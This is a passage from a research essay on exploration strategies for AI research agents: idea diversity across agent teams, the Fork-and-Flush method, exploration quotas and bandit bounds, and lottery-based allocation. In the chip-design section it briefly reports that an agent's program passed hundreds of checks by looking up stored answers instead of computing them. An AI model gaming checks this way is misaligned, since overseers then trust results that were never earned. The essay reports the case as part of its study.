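To measure idea diversity, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training (a model learning from its own predictions), ensembles and data filtering. At each step they computed the Shannon entropy of the families across the agents still at work:

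H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of agents whose idea belongs to family i. If all nine agents are in one family, H is 0 bits. With seven agents on self-training and two on ensembles it is 0.76 bits, and with nine agents in nine families it is 3.17. The undirected agents quickly concentrated on a few families, especially self-training, while the directed agents stayed spread out.

The agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Five of the methods that Wen and colleagues describe scored between 0.62 and 0.93, compared with 0.23 for human tuning. An allocator that shared the researchers' expectations might have funded few of those directions.

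It is harder to say that the variety of starting points caused the difference in score, because there was only one team of each kind. Wen and colleagues calculated their confidence bands for the entropy by resampling the agents within a team, so the bands can't show how much a second team would have differed. The directions also contained advice. The method that scored 0.93 began by probing the strong model's internal representations, and the suggestion to use interpretability tools may have led to it. A team of nine agents that all had the same direction would have helped to separate the value of the advice from that of variety.

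The entropy result also comes partly from the instructions, because an agent told to look inside the model will tend to propose ideas in the "model internal" family for as long as it follows that instruction.

### Five human ideas, one or none

Chen and colleagues ran the August experiments in the same study as their novelty filter, with the same kind of five-agent team. The starting ideas were 30 complete training methods written by 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. An agent given a human idea had to implement it faithfully, then improve on it. After a fair trial, the agent could drop the idea if something else clearly worked better.

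The first experiment compared 30 runs that each started from one human idea with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. All the agents in a run that started from a human idea shared that idea, so the comparison could not test whether giving agents different starting points helps.

A further experiment compared different starting ideas using jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. Seven teams had no human idea, and seven had one idea shared by all five agents. In another seven, each agent had a different idea from the seven that researchers had proposed for this problem. Chen and colleagues sorted the agents' methods into eight families and computed the entropy of the families over a moving window of eleven consecutive methods, where the maximum for eight families is 3 bits.

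Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits of diversity, equivalent to 3.7 equally common families. Teams with a shared idea started at 1.5 bits, equivalent to 2.8 families. This difference disappeared within about 20 methods, or four per agent. In the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the value when ten of eleven methods belong to one family.

The teams without human ideas had the highest average score at the end. But the three average scores stayed within one another's 95% intervals throughout, so this lead does not show that the human ideas did any harm. The experiment also suggests that agents that start in different places may not stay apart for long.

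Whether four methods per agent is enough depends on how quickly a direction produces useful results. In the running example, four tests of direction B would give at least one useful result 97% of the time. But if B needed a dozen rounds of development before it produced anything, it would look like a failure after four tests, and the team would move on.

Chen and colleagues also report that diversity did not track performance across the ten behaviours they studied. During a run, diversity stayed roughly flat or declined slightly while scores kept improving. This is weak evidence against diversity, because the best score so far cannot fall, whatever happens to diversity.

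Convergence also doesn't prove that the agents were stuck on their early approach. In the jailbreak runs, they switched from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, to preference optimisation once preference optimisation scored better, so they did respond to evidence about one alternative.

### Why the two studies may disagree

| | Wen and colleagues, April | Chen and colleagues, August |
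|---|---|---|
| Agents | 9 per team, Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 per team, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Task | Training a strong model with a weak teacher | Making a small model resist jailbreaks |
| Starting points | Vague directions | Complete methods written by researchers |
| Teams of each kind | 1 | 7 |
| Entropy measured across | Agents working at the same time | Eleven consecutive methods |
| Scores | Directed team clearly higher | No clear difference |

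The difference in April could be luck. When Chen and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time, the final scores for single runs ranged from 17.1% to 29.4%, but repeating a condition changed the score by more than the gaps between conditions. Comparing one team with one other is therefore unreliable, even when the gap is as large as April's. No one has published a repeat of the April comparison with several teams of each kind, so we don't know whether luck explains the difference.

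Some evidence suggests that the kind of starting point matters. While developing their system, Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents did much worse with these than with vague directions. Many ideas that sounded principled didn't work, and agents committed to them wasted computing time that they would otherwise have put into something else after early bad results. The human ideas in August may have caused a similar problem, since the agents had to implement them faithfully before changing anything. For three of the seven behaviours that researchers wrote ideas for, no human idea both passed the check on general capability and scored above zero.

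However, Claude's pool was also heavily skewed towards self-training, so it may have failed because it lacked variety, not because it was too detailed. Wen and colleagues describe these as preliminary results from development. Neither study compared vague directions with detailed ones written by the same people.

Explanations based on the task or the model are conjecture. The August agents began with a shared survey of the literature and tended to follow its dominant methods. If one family of methods is the best defence against jailbreaks, agents are right to converge on it, and starting them elsewhere only delays that convergence. Claude Opus 4.8 may also need less guidance than Opus 4.6. Testing either idea would require running both models on the same task.

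The shared leaderboard could easily have drawn the five agents towards one family of methods, too. In August, every agent saw a ranking of all the team's methods before making its next proposal, and could extend the leading method's code. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) notes that some ways of having agents interact can make them converge prematurely. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) likewise treats each proposal from a group of agents as a product of their shared history rather than an independent sample.

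But the April agents shared their findings too, and the directed team stayed diverse, so sharing alone can't explain the contrast. Sharing also seems to be useful. Wen and colleagues got the best results when they gave agents the fullest access to one another's findings, by copying everything into each workspace. In August, a team working on sycophancy without the shared forum scored 17.1%, compared with 23.3% for a team that had it, though each figure comes from a single run. Isolating agents to protect diversity might therefore hurt results more than the added diversity helps them.

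### Idea basins

An agent can also settle into one approach without teammates to copy. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on each of 13 long research and engineering tasks, from packing shapes into a rectangle to locating the source of groundwater pollution. On one programming-contest problem, the eight final scores ranged from 68.3 to 100. The gaps persisted even when the weaker runs had much more computing time.

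To see where the runs were searching, the researchers mapped the programs that the agents submitted. A language model described what each program does, so that coding style would not affect the result, then compared the descriptions three at a time and judged which were most alike. A statistical method placed the programs in the two-dimensional arrangement that best fitted these judgments. The resulting maps agreed with 85% of the judgments held back for testing, compared with 50% by chance and 56% for a rule that used only which run each program came from.

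Programs from one run mostly stayed in one region of the map, which Cai, Ziakas and colleagues call an idea basin. On another contest problem, AHC014, the two best runs shared a basin and all the others were in a different one. This is close to direct evidence of lock-in, because the two best runs show that the others were missing a better basin. The pattern did not hold on a job-scheduling task, where the basins overlapped heavily and runs moved freely between them.

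### Fork-and-Flush

Their remedy combines copying an agent's work with clearing its chat history:

1. Four agents start with nothing, and each gets about 6% of the total budget. The one with the highest score becomes the leader.
2. The leader works alone until a third of the budget is gone.
3. Four new agents each receive a copy of the leader's files but none of its conversation. Each gets about 6% of the budget.
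4. The new agent with the highest score becomes the leader, and the algorithm discards the others.
5. The leader works alone until two thirds of the budget is gone. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat, and the last leader uses whatever remains.

Branches take up about 72% of the budget in this schedule, and about 54% of the budget goes to branches that the algorithm discards. The final solution therefore gets less than half the computing time of a single uninterrupted run.

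Cai, Ziakas and colleagues compared this with a single long run and with the best of four independent runs, giving every method the same total budget. They rescaled each task's scores so that the worst run counted as 0 and the best as 1. In a separate comparison on 11 of the tasks, they tested forking and clearing on their own.

| Method | Average over 13 tasks | Average over 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|
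| Single run | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Best of four runs | 0.54 | – |
| Clearing the chat only | – | 0.55 |
| Forking only | – | 0.57 |
| Fork-and-Flush | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Fork-and-Flush had the highest average score on 12 of the 13 tasks, usually with five runs per task. The exception was a code-breaking task, where it solved about 145 of 200 instances, while single runs solved 155.

Clearing the chat and forking each helped on their own, but on some tasks only the combination worked. On AHC014, single runs averaged 23.7, clearing the chat gave 23.0, forking gave 24.6, and the two together gave 57.5. This is probably because copies that keep the old conversation tend to resume the old line of thought, while a single agent with a cleared history might switch to a worse approach and has no other copies to replace it.

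In one run of the shape-packing task, three of the four new agents barely moved on the map. The fourth jumped 43 times the usual distance between submissions, landed in a different basin and won. The run finished at 93.9, compared with 84.6 for the median single run. When the map was drawn a different way, the jump was only 10 times the usual distance, but that was still more than twice the longest step in any single run. Other runs improved without leaving their basin, so moving to a new basin is only part of why the method works.

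Waiting for a search to stall before intervening worked poorly. In early trials, 15 of 25 runs used up their budget before the rule detected a stall, partly because tiny improvements kept resetting its timer. A fixed schedule avoids this problem. Yang and Cao's rule, which is based on recent progress, could have a similar weakness because it counts improvements of any size.

Forking can only select among differences that arise by chance. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues studied when such differences are largest by having three small models solve logic puzzles of increasing size. Runs gave similar results when the puzzles were very easy or far too hard. Results differed most when a model performed about halfway between random guessing and a strong conventional solver. Open-ended research probably often falls in this middle range, but the puzzle results don't show that.

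Different starting places would help less with a direction the AI has dismissed, because all the branches run on the same model and share its prior. If that model would start on direction B only 1% of the time, there would be about an 11% chance that any of the twelve branches in a run would try it. Even if one did, B would have to outscore three rivals after using only 6% of the budget, which favours directions that produce good results early.

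### Variety as insurance

Starting agents in different places can help even when the alternative plans are no better in principle, because an agent may be unable to carry out the plan it would try first. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues found evidence of this in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (2025), a study led by Meta. They analysed 11,000 attempts by AI agents at MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle. Agents could win bronze, silver or gold medals based on how they would have ranked against the human entrants.

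Agents began each task by drafting up to five ideas. Audran-Reiss and colleagues recorded which type of model each idea would train, such as a decision tree or a neural network for images, and measured the variety of these choices by their entropy. Agents with higher entropy won more medals. But the agents fell into two clusters. Those running on OpenAI's o3 and gpt-oss planned to train an average of 3.5 types of model per task and did well, while those running on three other language models planned 2.8 and did worse. The correlation may exist because better language models produce more varied ideas and also carry them out more skillfully.

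They therefore ran an experiment with one model, DeepSeek R1, on 22 of the tasks, with ten attempts at each. In the ordinary prompt, they asked agents for different ideas, starting with a simple one and ending with advanced ones. In the altered prompt, they dropped these instructions and asked for similar ideas. With the altered prompt, agents' first drafts used at most two types of model on 70% of tasks, up from 40%. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points with one search method and by 8.4 with another.

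About half of that drop came from two competitions on converting written text into its spoken form. Agents with the altered prompt repeatedly tried to use the same language model, T5, and ran out of time. Agents with the ordinary prompt sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other plans to fall back on. Variety helped here more by protecting agents against failed implementations than by leading them to better ideas.

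The altered prompt also removed the request to start with something simple. Simple first attempts are more likely to run, so removing that request may account for some of the lost medals. The experiment also shows only that suppressing variety does harm. It did not test whether agents would win more medals with more variety than the ordinary prompt gave them.

This kind of insurance should become less valuable as agents get better at writing and running code, and DeepSeek R1 is well behind the models of late 2026. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect variety to matter more for finding good ideas as implementation improves, but say this benefit is hard to measure while so many attempts fail for practical reasons. An agent that can diagnose a failure can also repair the plan. Wen and colleagues give the example of a training run that collapses because of a bad setting. A search guided only by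 scores might abandon the whole direction, while an agent that reads the logs could fix the setting and try again.

### Telling agents that familiar routes will fail

A more forceful way to move agents is to tell them that the usual approaches can't succeed. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap*, did this in some of their eight trials of AI agents on problems in chip-design software. They told all the agents in some branches of the search, "Previously explored approaches cannot reach the final goal." This claim served only to push the search away from well-known methods, and an agent could not use it as a step in a proof.

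The trials had mixed results. In one, agents looked for a way to connect points on a chip with little total wire while keeping the path from the source to each point short. After 4.8 hours, they found a construction that keeps both quantities within twice their theoretical lower bounds. Two other branches looked for an exact solution to the same problem and had not found one after about 19 and 22 hours. A trial on arranging the components of a chip missed its target of a 5% improvement on both sets of test designs. In another trial, a program passed hundreds of checks by looking up stored answers instead of computing them.

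Zhu and colleagues had no comparison group for the instruction, so they can't tell whether it contributed to the successes. Fork-and-Flush included a better test of a milder version. In each round after the first, two of the four new agents were told to choose a fundamentally different approach, even if their results got worse at first. Those agents won 81 of 178 rounds, when about 89 would be expected if the instruction made no difference. The test measured only which agents won, so the instruction may still have led some of them to try approaches less like the existing ones without finding anything better.

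The stronger instruction can also be wrong. In one of the chip-design trials, agents studied the source code of an existing tool and proved that 9 of its 40 operations were redundant. Removing them saved computing time and left the results on 66 test circuits unchanged. An agent that took the failure of familiar approaches as fact might not have studied that code.

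## How much of the budget should be reserved for exploration?

Assigning a starting point gets a doubted direction tested in a single run. An exploration quota makes such testing a standing rule by reserving a share of the budget for directions the allocator ranks low. But most low-ranked directions probably deserve their ranking, so most of the reserved experiments will produce less than the ones they replace.

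### Constant, declining and fixed schedules

A constant quota reserves the same share throughout. OpenEvolve, an open-source system that improves programs by evolution, does roughly this. It picks the program to modify at random 20% of the time and otherwise favours programs that score well (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026, *FML-bench*). A declining quota shrinks as results accumulate or money runs out. A fixed schedule sets the stages in advance, as Fork-and-Flush does. The AI Scientist-v2 uses 10% of its steps for a basic implementation, 20% for tuning, 50% for "creative research" and 20% for checking which parts of the result matter.

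The schedules soon diverge. The table gives the average number of exploratory experiments under four simple rules, where t is the number of the current experiment.

| Rule | In the first 100 | In the first 1,000 | In the first 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant share of 10% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of 1/√t | 19 | 62 | 199 |
| Share of 1/t | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| First 100 experiments, then none | 100 | 100 | 100 |

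If a constant share of experiments goes to exploration, regret grows in proportion to the number of experiments, because the allocator keeps running worse experiments after it has found the best direction. Auer and colleagues proved, in the paper that introduced UCB1, that regret can grow only logarithmically if the share falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of experiments so far. But the share has to start high enough, and how high depends on the gap between the best direction and the next best, which isn't known in advance. A constant quota is also better when conditions change. If an old direction becomes productive after 5,000 experiments, an allocator with a constant quota will detect this far sooner than one whose exploration share has fallen to one in 5,000.

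Some systems tie exploration to the money left. In *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) multiply an optimism bonus by the unspent fraction of the budget, so the bonus is half as large when half the money is gone. When they stopped the bonus from shrinking, the system's average score over a run fell in all six comparisons. It fell from 0.95 to 0.92 on one geometry problem and from 0.78 to 0.41 on another. But the test also changed how the system credited progress and chose programs to modify, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the shrinking bonus.

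A schedule that suits one budget may not suit another. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila and Maurya (2026) had small language models solve mathematics problems by searching a tree of reasoning steps. One method merged similar paths and permanently discarded the rest. It reached candidate answers efficiently but then ran out of paths and could not improve, however much budget remained.

### A loss that no schedule can avoid

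Bandit theory sets a limit on what any schedule can achieve. Suppose there are K directions and T trials, with T at least as large as K. For every rule there is some set of payoffs that makes its expected regret at least

R(T) ≥ c·√(KT),

where c is a small positive constant that doesn't depend on K, T or the rule. In words, the worst-case loss grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of directions times the number of trials.

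The reasoning is similar to Liu and Li's for a bad prior. Detecting an advantage of Δ takes roughly 1/Δ² trials on each of the K directions, or K/Δ² in total. When Δ is about √(K/T), the search uses about all T trials in the programme, and losing Δ on most of them adds up to a loss of about √(KT).

Longer programmes can therefore explore longer lists of directions. With K = 25 directions, √(KT) is 50 for T = 100 trials, or 0.5 per trial, and 500 for T = 10,000, or 0.05 per trial. UCB1's logarithmic regret is consistent with the bound because it assumes a fixed gap as T grows, whereas the gap that gives the worst-case regret shrinks.

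The bound concerns a case where the best direction is only slightly better than the rest, so missing it loses little per trial. It doesn't determine how large a quota should be. Lock-in is more worrying when a neglected direction is much better than the others. A few tests of that direction would reveal its advantage, so the quota needed depends on how many unproductive directions the allocator has to test first.

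### When does a quota pay for itself?

Suppose a laboratory runs 100 experiments a quarter. In its established directions, each experiment yields one unit of useful results. It reserves 10 experiments for neglected directions and tests one of 25 each quarter. In 24 of these, an experiment yields only 0.2 units, so testing one reduces the laboratory's output by 8 units that quarter. The remaining direction yields 2 units per experiment. Once the laboratory finds it, the other 90 experiments move there and produce an extra 90 units a quarter.

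The chance that the laboratory has found the good direction before quarter t begins is (t − 1)/25. After T quarters, for T up to 25, the expected gain is therefore

90 · [0 + 1 + … + (T − 1)]/25 = 1.8·T(T − 1),

and the cost is 8T. After five quarters the gain is 36 units and the cost is 40. After six the gain is 54 and the cost is 48, so the quota pays for itself from the sixth quarter.

That is an average over very different outcomes. After six quarters, there is an 80% chance that the laboratory has gained nothing yet and is 48 units behind, and a 20% chance that it is between 42 and 402 units ahead. The chance of being ahead does not exceed 50% until the fifteenth quarter, nearly four years in. A manager who judged the quota after six quarters would usually conclude that it had failed, even though starting it was the right decision.

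The calculation also assumes that a good direction exists. If that is only a possibility, the wait is longer.

| Chance that one of the 25 is good | Quarter in which the quota breaks even on average |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 25% | 19 |
| 10% | 36 if the quota ends after quarter 25, 117 if it continues |

If the chance is 10%, the quota takes nine years to recover its cost, even if the laboratory ends the quota once it has tested every direction. If the chance is below about 9%, a permanent quota never breaks even, because its expected gain in any quarter is at most 90 units times that chance, which is less than the 8 units it costs.

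The right size therefore depends on an estimate that the allocator may get wrong. If it thinks the chance is 5% when the truth is 50%, it will abolish a permanent quota as wasteful and never see the evidence that would correct its estimate. This is the same self-confirming error as before, but now about neglected directions as a group. An allocator that sets the quota from its own estimates can lose the protection the quota was meant to give.

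Failed tests are also a weaker reason to stop exploring than they seem. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one of 25 candidate directions is good, with each equally likely to be the good one. If the first 12 tests fail, the chance that a good direction exists drops to 34%, but only 13 candidates remain, so the chance that the next test succeeds rises from 2% to 2.6%. This assumes at most one good direction and reliable tests. The case for continuing weakens if the failures suggest that the allocator's low rankings are generally right.

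Timing can matter more than the share. Each test costs 8 units and has a 1-in-25 chance of adding up to 100 units in every later quarter, which is worth 4 units a quarter on average. A test is therefore worthwhile if more than two quarters remain after it, and earlier tests are worth more. If the laboratory could spend its whole budget on testing 10 directions a quarter, it would finish testing in the third quarter and break even in the fifth. After six quarters it would be 140 units ahead, compared with 6 under the constant quota. With a 10% chance of a good direction, it would break even in quarter 23 instead of quarter 36 under the quota.

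Few laboratories could do all their exploration at the start. It would reduce their output by 80% for the first two quarters and leave nothing for directions that someone proposes later. A declining quota is a compromise that allows heavy testing at the start and keeps a small reserve for later proposals.

### What Google measured

Some of the best evidence on a working quota comes from video recommendations. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied a short-video platform with billions of users. Its recommender got feedback only on the videos it showed, so it seldom showed new or little-watched ones. Su and colleagues reserved some slots for these videos and let the usual system fill the rest.

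To measure the effect of exploration on the catalogue, the researchers divided both the users and the videos into groups, and each group of users saw only its own videos. An ordinary A/B test divides only the users, so it would have missed this effect, because the system can recommend a good video found by exploration in one group to the other group as well. The researchers also kept the shares of users and videos equal, for example 5% of users with 5% of videos, because a small group of users exploring the whole catalogue would hardly change it. A video lost access to the reserved slots once it had a set number of positive interactions, and only later interactions counted.

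| Positive interactions after leaving the reserved slots | Period | Change in the number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

The bottom rows matter most because they show that the number of major hits rose by about half, much like the number of modest successes, so the reserved slots did not mainly help mediocre videos. The weekly gap between the groups also widened over time, because creators whose videos got a chance went on to make more videos that did well.

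To see whether users benefit from a larger catalogue, Su and colleagues hid a random part of it from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell. The loss was larger when more videos were hidden, and it grew over the four weeks. This suggests that exploration benefits users but doesn't show it directly, because hiding videos at random is different from adding newly discovered ones. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may level off once the catalogue is large enough.

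Exploration also helped by giving the recommender better data. In a separate test, a model trained on data from an exploring system satisfied users more than one trained on data from the usual system, and its advantage was still growing after three months. But standard A/B tests of exploration often show no effect or a loss, so an allocator that reviewed its exploration quota every few weeks could easily cancel it before the benefits appeared.

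Su and colleagues also tried a version of Thompson sampling in place of reserved slots. It raised the number of videos passing the first two thresholds by only 5.3% and 5.7%. The two systems probably explored by different amounts, so this is not a fair comparison of the methods. But the small increases are consistent with the earlier calculations, in which a rule based on the allocator's uncertainty did little for the options the allocator doubted most.

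The study doesn't report how many slots were reserved, so we can't infer from it what share is best. Videos are also far easier to test than research directions. A hundred viewers can show within days that a video deserves more exposure, while a research direction may need months of expensive work before anyone can judge it.

### High-risk grants

Research funders have run something like exploration quotas for over 20 years. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has separate programmes for risky research that could have a large impact. NIH's *ACD Working Group on High-Risk, High-Reward Programs* explains that such research is unlikely to do well in traditional review because of the risk. The oldest of the four awards that NIH lists, the Pioneer Award, dates from 2004. The Transformative Research Award followed in 2009 and requires no preliminary data, which removes one of the main obstacles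 for an untested direction. NIH spent $46 million on the Transformative Research Award in 2018, or about 0.1% of its budget.

*Evaluation of the Research Outputs from the 2010-2012 NIH Transformative Research Awards* (Tinkle, Han and colleagues, 2021) compared these awards with the R01, NIH's standard research grant. The transformative awards produced significantly more publications and citations after adjusting for cost, length, field and whether a team or one person led the work. Surveys of awardees and senior scientists also suggested that they had more potential to change a field, but too few people responded for firm conclusions. Compared with the Pioneer Award, transformative awards received fewer citations per grant but more per publication.

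These results don't show that the quota caused the difference, because NIH did not assign the awards at random. Scientists who win a competition for bold ideas may be unusually productive on any grant. Citations are also a poor test of whether ordinary review had wrongly dismissed a direction. Testing that would require knowing how the same projects fared in ordinary review and what would have happened to them without the special award.

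The short evaluation window is also a problem. Tinkle and colleagues counted results only until one year after each project ended, but they suggest that transformative research may take a decade or more to recognise. If so, the evaluation would miss much of the research the programme was meant to support.

A quota also needs a way to move its successes into the main budget. In the break-even example, the good direction receives the other 90 experiments as soon as the laboratory finds it. Human funders may not act so readily. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, found that NIH renews risky grants at markedly lower rates than less risky ones, after controlling for the investigator, the grant and the institution. The penalty was larger in novel areas and for novice investigators. Some of it may be justified, since risky projects should fail more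 often. But if the allocator that rated a direction poorly also decides whether to expand it, a discovery made under the quota may never be followed up.

### The case for greedy choice

Reserved experiments are wasteful if ordinary work already supplies the missing evidence. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) shows when this happens. Each decision in the paper's setting concerns a new case, such as a patient with a particular medical record. The payoff of treatment i is Xᵀβᵢ plus noise, where X lists the patient's features and βᵢ lists unknown weights. A greedy rule gives each patient the treatment that currently looks best for them.

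With two treatments, they prove that the greedy rule's regret grows at the best possible rate if the patients are varied enough. Their condition, called covariate diversity, is that for every list of weights u,

λ_min(E[XXᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0}]) ≥ λ₀ > 0,

where the indicator 1{…} keeps only patients for whom the weighted sum Xᵀu is at least zero, and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue, which measures how much the features vary in the direction where they vary least. Whatever the current estimates are, each treatment then looks best for a varied set of patients. The stream of patients does the exploring.

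Some research may work like this. A laboratory that faces a new problem each week might consider B worse than A in general but better for one problem in ten. A greedy allocator would keep testing B on those problems and could discover that B is better than it had estimated. In the lock-in example, however, B looks worse on every experiment, so the greedy allocator never tests it. Choices among large research directions are usually closer to the lock-in example, because there are few of them and the alternatives look much the same each time.

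The proof also covers only two options. With more options, or without enough variety, Bastani and colleagues can show only that the greedy rule finds the best policy with some probability. When it doesn't, its regret grows in proportion to time. They propose Greedy-First, which starts greedy, tests statistically whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should, and begins to explore only if they are not. They also cite a later comparison on 524 datasets, in which greedy choice beat a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400.

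Greedy choice also works well for AI research agents. Zou and colleagues gave six agents 18 machine learning tasks, with 100 steps per run and three runs per task. All the agents used GPT-5.4 and the same tools for editing and running code, so they differed mainly in how they searched. The greedy agent, which keeps a change only if it improves the score, had an average improvement of 0.192, compared with 0.193 for the best tree search, 0.151 for OpenEvolve, and 0.132 for an agent using UCT.

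The averages don't show how sharply results differed between tasks. Zou and colleagues grouped the tasks by how easily code changes produced gains, and added an agent called AdaptiveSearch, which searches greedily at first and branches out when progress stalls.

| Agent | All 18 tasks | 9 tasks with frequent gains | 9 tasks with rare gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.192 | 0.349 | 0.035 |
| AdaptiveSearch | 0.208 | 0.345 | 0.071 |

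Greedy search ranked first of the seven agents where gains were frequent and sixth where they were rare, which suggests that the exploration quota should depend on recent progress. AdaptiveSearch, for example, branches only when its last 50 steps show that progress has stalled, so branching can use at most about half its budget. In the Fork-and-Flush trials, however, a rule that waited for a stall often triggered too late.

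The evidence for AdaptiveSearch is preliminary. Zou and colleagues sorted the tasks using the agents' own results, so a difference in results between the groups is less surprising. For each task, AdaptiveSearch also used a setting taken from the earlier runs, an advantage the other agents did not have. Its lead of 0.015 over the tree search is small compared with the variation between runs on many of the tasks.

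*FML-bench* (2025), which used eight problems, found that agents with more diverse exploration did better. A later study found no relationship between final scores and the number of distinct kinds of solution an agent tried. The later study probably deserves more weight because it had more tasks and better control over the agents' tools. But both studies looked at ways to improve a given program, where the score arrives after each step, so they provide little evidence about a direction that looks bad for its first hundred experiments.

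Short horizons also favour greedy choice. In the break-even example, a test is worthwhile only if more than two quarters remain after it, or more than 20 if the chance that a good direction exists is only 10%. Tests that need more experiments have a similar effect. If the laboratory needed 50 experiments to judge a direction instead of 10, the constant quota would break even in quarter 27 instead of quarter 6, even if a good direction were certain to exist.

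An exploration quota should reserve money or computing time rather than a number of experiments, since ten experiments could take anything from a trivial share of the budget to most of it. Zhang and colleagues consider K directions with equal gains per step, where one is cheap and the others each cost κ times as much. They prove that a rule that ignores cost can end up with only about 1/K + 1/κ of the attainable value. With ten directions and a fivefold difference in cost, that is 30%.

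### When breadth matters most

Breadth is most valuable when many directions look plausible but few are competitive. Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, make this exact. Suppose G of K directions are competitive, meaning that their best achievable result is close to the best overall. If an allocator tests C different directions, the chance that at least one is competitive is

P = 1 − (K−G choose C)/(K choose C),

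where "n choose C" is the number of ways to pick C things from n. With K = 25 and G = 1 this is C/25, as in the break-even example. Five tests then have a 20% chance of success. With two competitive directions the chance is 37%, with five it is 71%, and with ten it is 94%. A large quota is hard to justify in the last case, because a few tests are nearly certain to find something good and the rest of the budget is better spent on developing it.

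They also derive a simpler rule, that testing (K/G)·ln(1/δ) directions is enough for a success probability of 1 − δ. If one direction in 20 is competitive, that comes to about 14 directions for a 50% chance, 46 for 90% and 60 for 95%. The rule is conservative and can give a number larger than the number of directions available. With 25 directions, one of them good, it gives 58 for a 90% chance, when 23 would be enough.

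AIM is a system in which a language model groups ideas into directions, ranks them, and decides for each branch of the search whether to explore or exploit. It had the highest average score on both sets of tasks it was tested on, with 67.0% against 65.4% for the next best system on one and 55.8% against 50.9% on the other. On a task of speeding up part of a language model, replacing AIM's flexible budget with a fixed schedule of five rounds of five branches lowered the score from 90.5% to 88.1%. This is modest evidence, from one task, that adjusting the amount of exploration helps.

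Exploring more broadly did not help on a task about choosing training data. AdaEvolve, which keeps refining its best program, scored 82.7%, while AIM scored 61.8%. Choi and colleagues conjecture that success on this task depends mostly on refining a single recipe. They also point out that some directions need a lot of refinement before their quality is clear, so an allocator that gives every experiment to a new direction may misjudge them.

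The formula assumes that every direction is equally likely to be competitive before testing, which would mean the allocator's ranking carries no information. If the ranking is good, testing from the top down finds a competitive direction sooner than the formula predicts. If the ranking is badly wrong, testing in that order can be much worse than testing at random. For example, if the only five competitive directions were at the bottom of a list of 25, the allocator would not reach one until its twenty-first test, while five directions chosen at random would have a 71% chance of including at least one.

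## Who should choose what the exploration quota is spent on?

An allocator that ranks directions badly can waste even a generous exploration quota if it also decides how to spend it. If it is told to fund ten neglected directions, it will probably pick the ten it finds most promising, and the ones it ranks lowest will still get nothing. This is a filtered quota, in which the allocator uses its own prior to choose or screen what gets funded. PrimeScientist's search rule has a similar effect, since it makes a plan with a low prior less likely to be tested.

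### A good direction ranked 40th

Suppose a laboratory reserves 10 experiments a quarter for 50 neglected directions. Experiments succeed 60% of the time in one direction and never in the other 49. The allocator ranks the good direction 40th. If it gives one experiment a quarter to each of its top ten, and its ranking stays the same, it never tests the good direction. Doubling the quota would only add the directions ranked 11th to 20th. The laboratory would have to quadruple the quota to 40 experiments to reach the good direction.

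The ranking should change as the top ten fail, but it can take years to reach the lowest-ranked direction. Suppose the allocator's belief about each of the first 39 directions is Beta(1,4), with an average of 20%, and about the 40th is Beta(1,19), with an average of 5%. Each of the 39 has to fail 15 times before its average drops to 5%. That adds up to 585 experiments, or more than 14 years at 10 a quarter.

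With a lottery, the ranking no longer affects the choice. Each quarter the laboratory draws one untried direction at random and gives it all ten experiments. The good direction is equally likely to come up in any of the 50 quarters, so the average wait is 25.5 quarters, or more than six years. That is slow, but a larger quota now helps. With 20 experiments a quarter, the laboratory could draw two directions at a time and cut the average wait to 13 quarters.

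| How the laboratory spends 10 experiments a quarter | First test if the good direction ranks 5th | First test if it ranks 40th |
|---|---|---|
| One each for the top ten, with a fixed ranking | Quarter 1 | Never |
| All ten for the highest-ranked untried direction | Quarter 5 | Quarter 40 |
| All ten for an untried direction drawn by lottery | Quarter 25.5 on average | Quarter 25.5 on average |
| Ranking and lottery in alternate quarters | Quarter 9 at the latest | About quarter 33 on average |

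Much of the damage in the first row comes from fully testing the same directions more than once. An allocator that never repeats a full test will eventually reach the 40th direction, even with a bad ranking. Alternating between the ranking and the lottery adds at most four quarters when the ranking is good and saves about seven when it is bad.

The laboratory could also draw ten untried directions by lottery each quarter and run only one experiment on each, which would cover all 50 in five quarters. But a single experiment would miss the good direction 40% of the time, and would nearly always miss a direction that needs several rounds of development before it works.

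### Filters that come before and after the choice

A lottery controls only one decision, and the allocator's prior can still influence several others. If a language model writes the list of 50 directions, the lottery can't pick one the model didn't propose. The model may also write the detailed plan for the winning direction, and it may turn an unfamiliar idea into a slight variation on a familiar one.

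If a judge has to approve each plan before it gets computing time, that review is the next filter. Early stopping comes after it. A rule that drops a direction if its first two attempts fail would lose the good direction in the example 16% of the time. If the good direction had a 50% chance of passing each of four such filters, it would pass all four only about 6% of the time.

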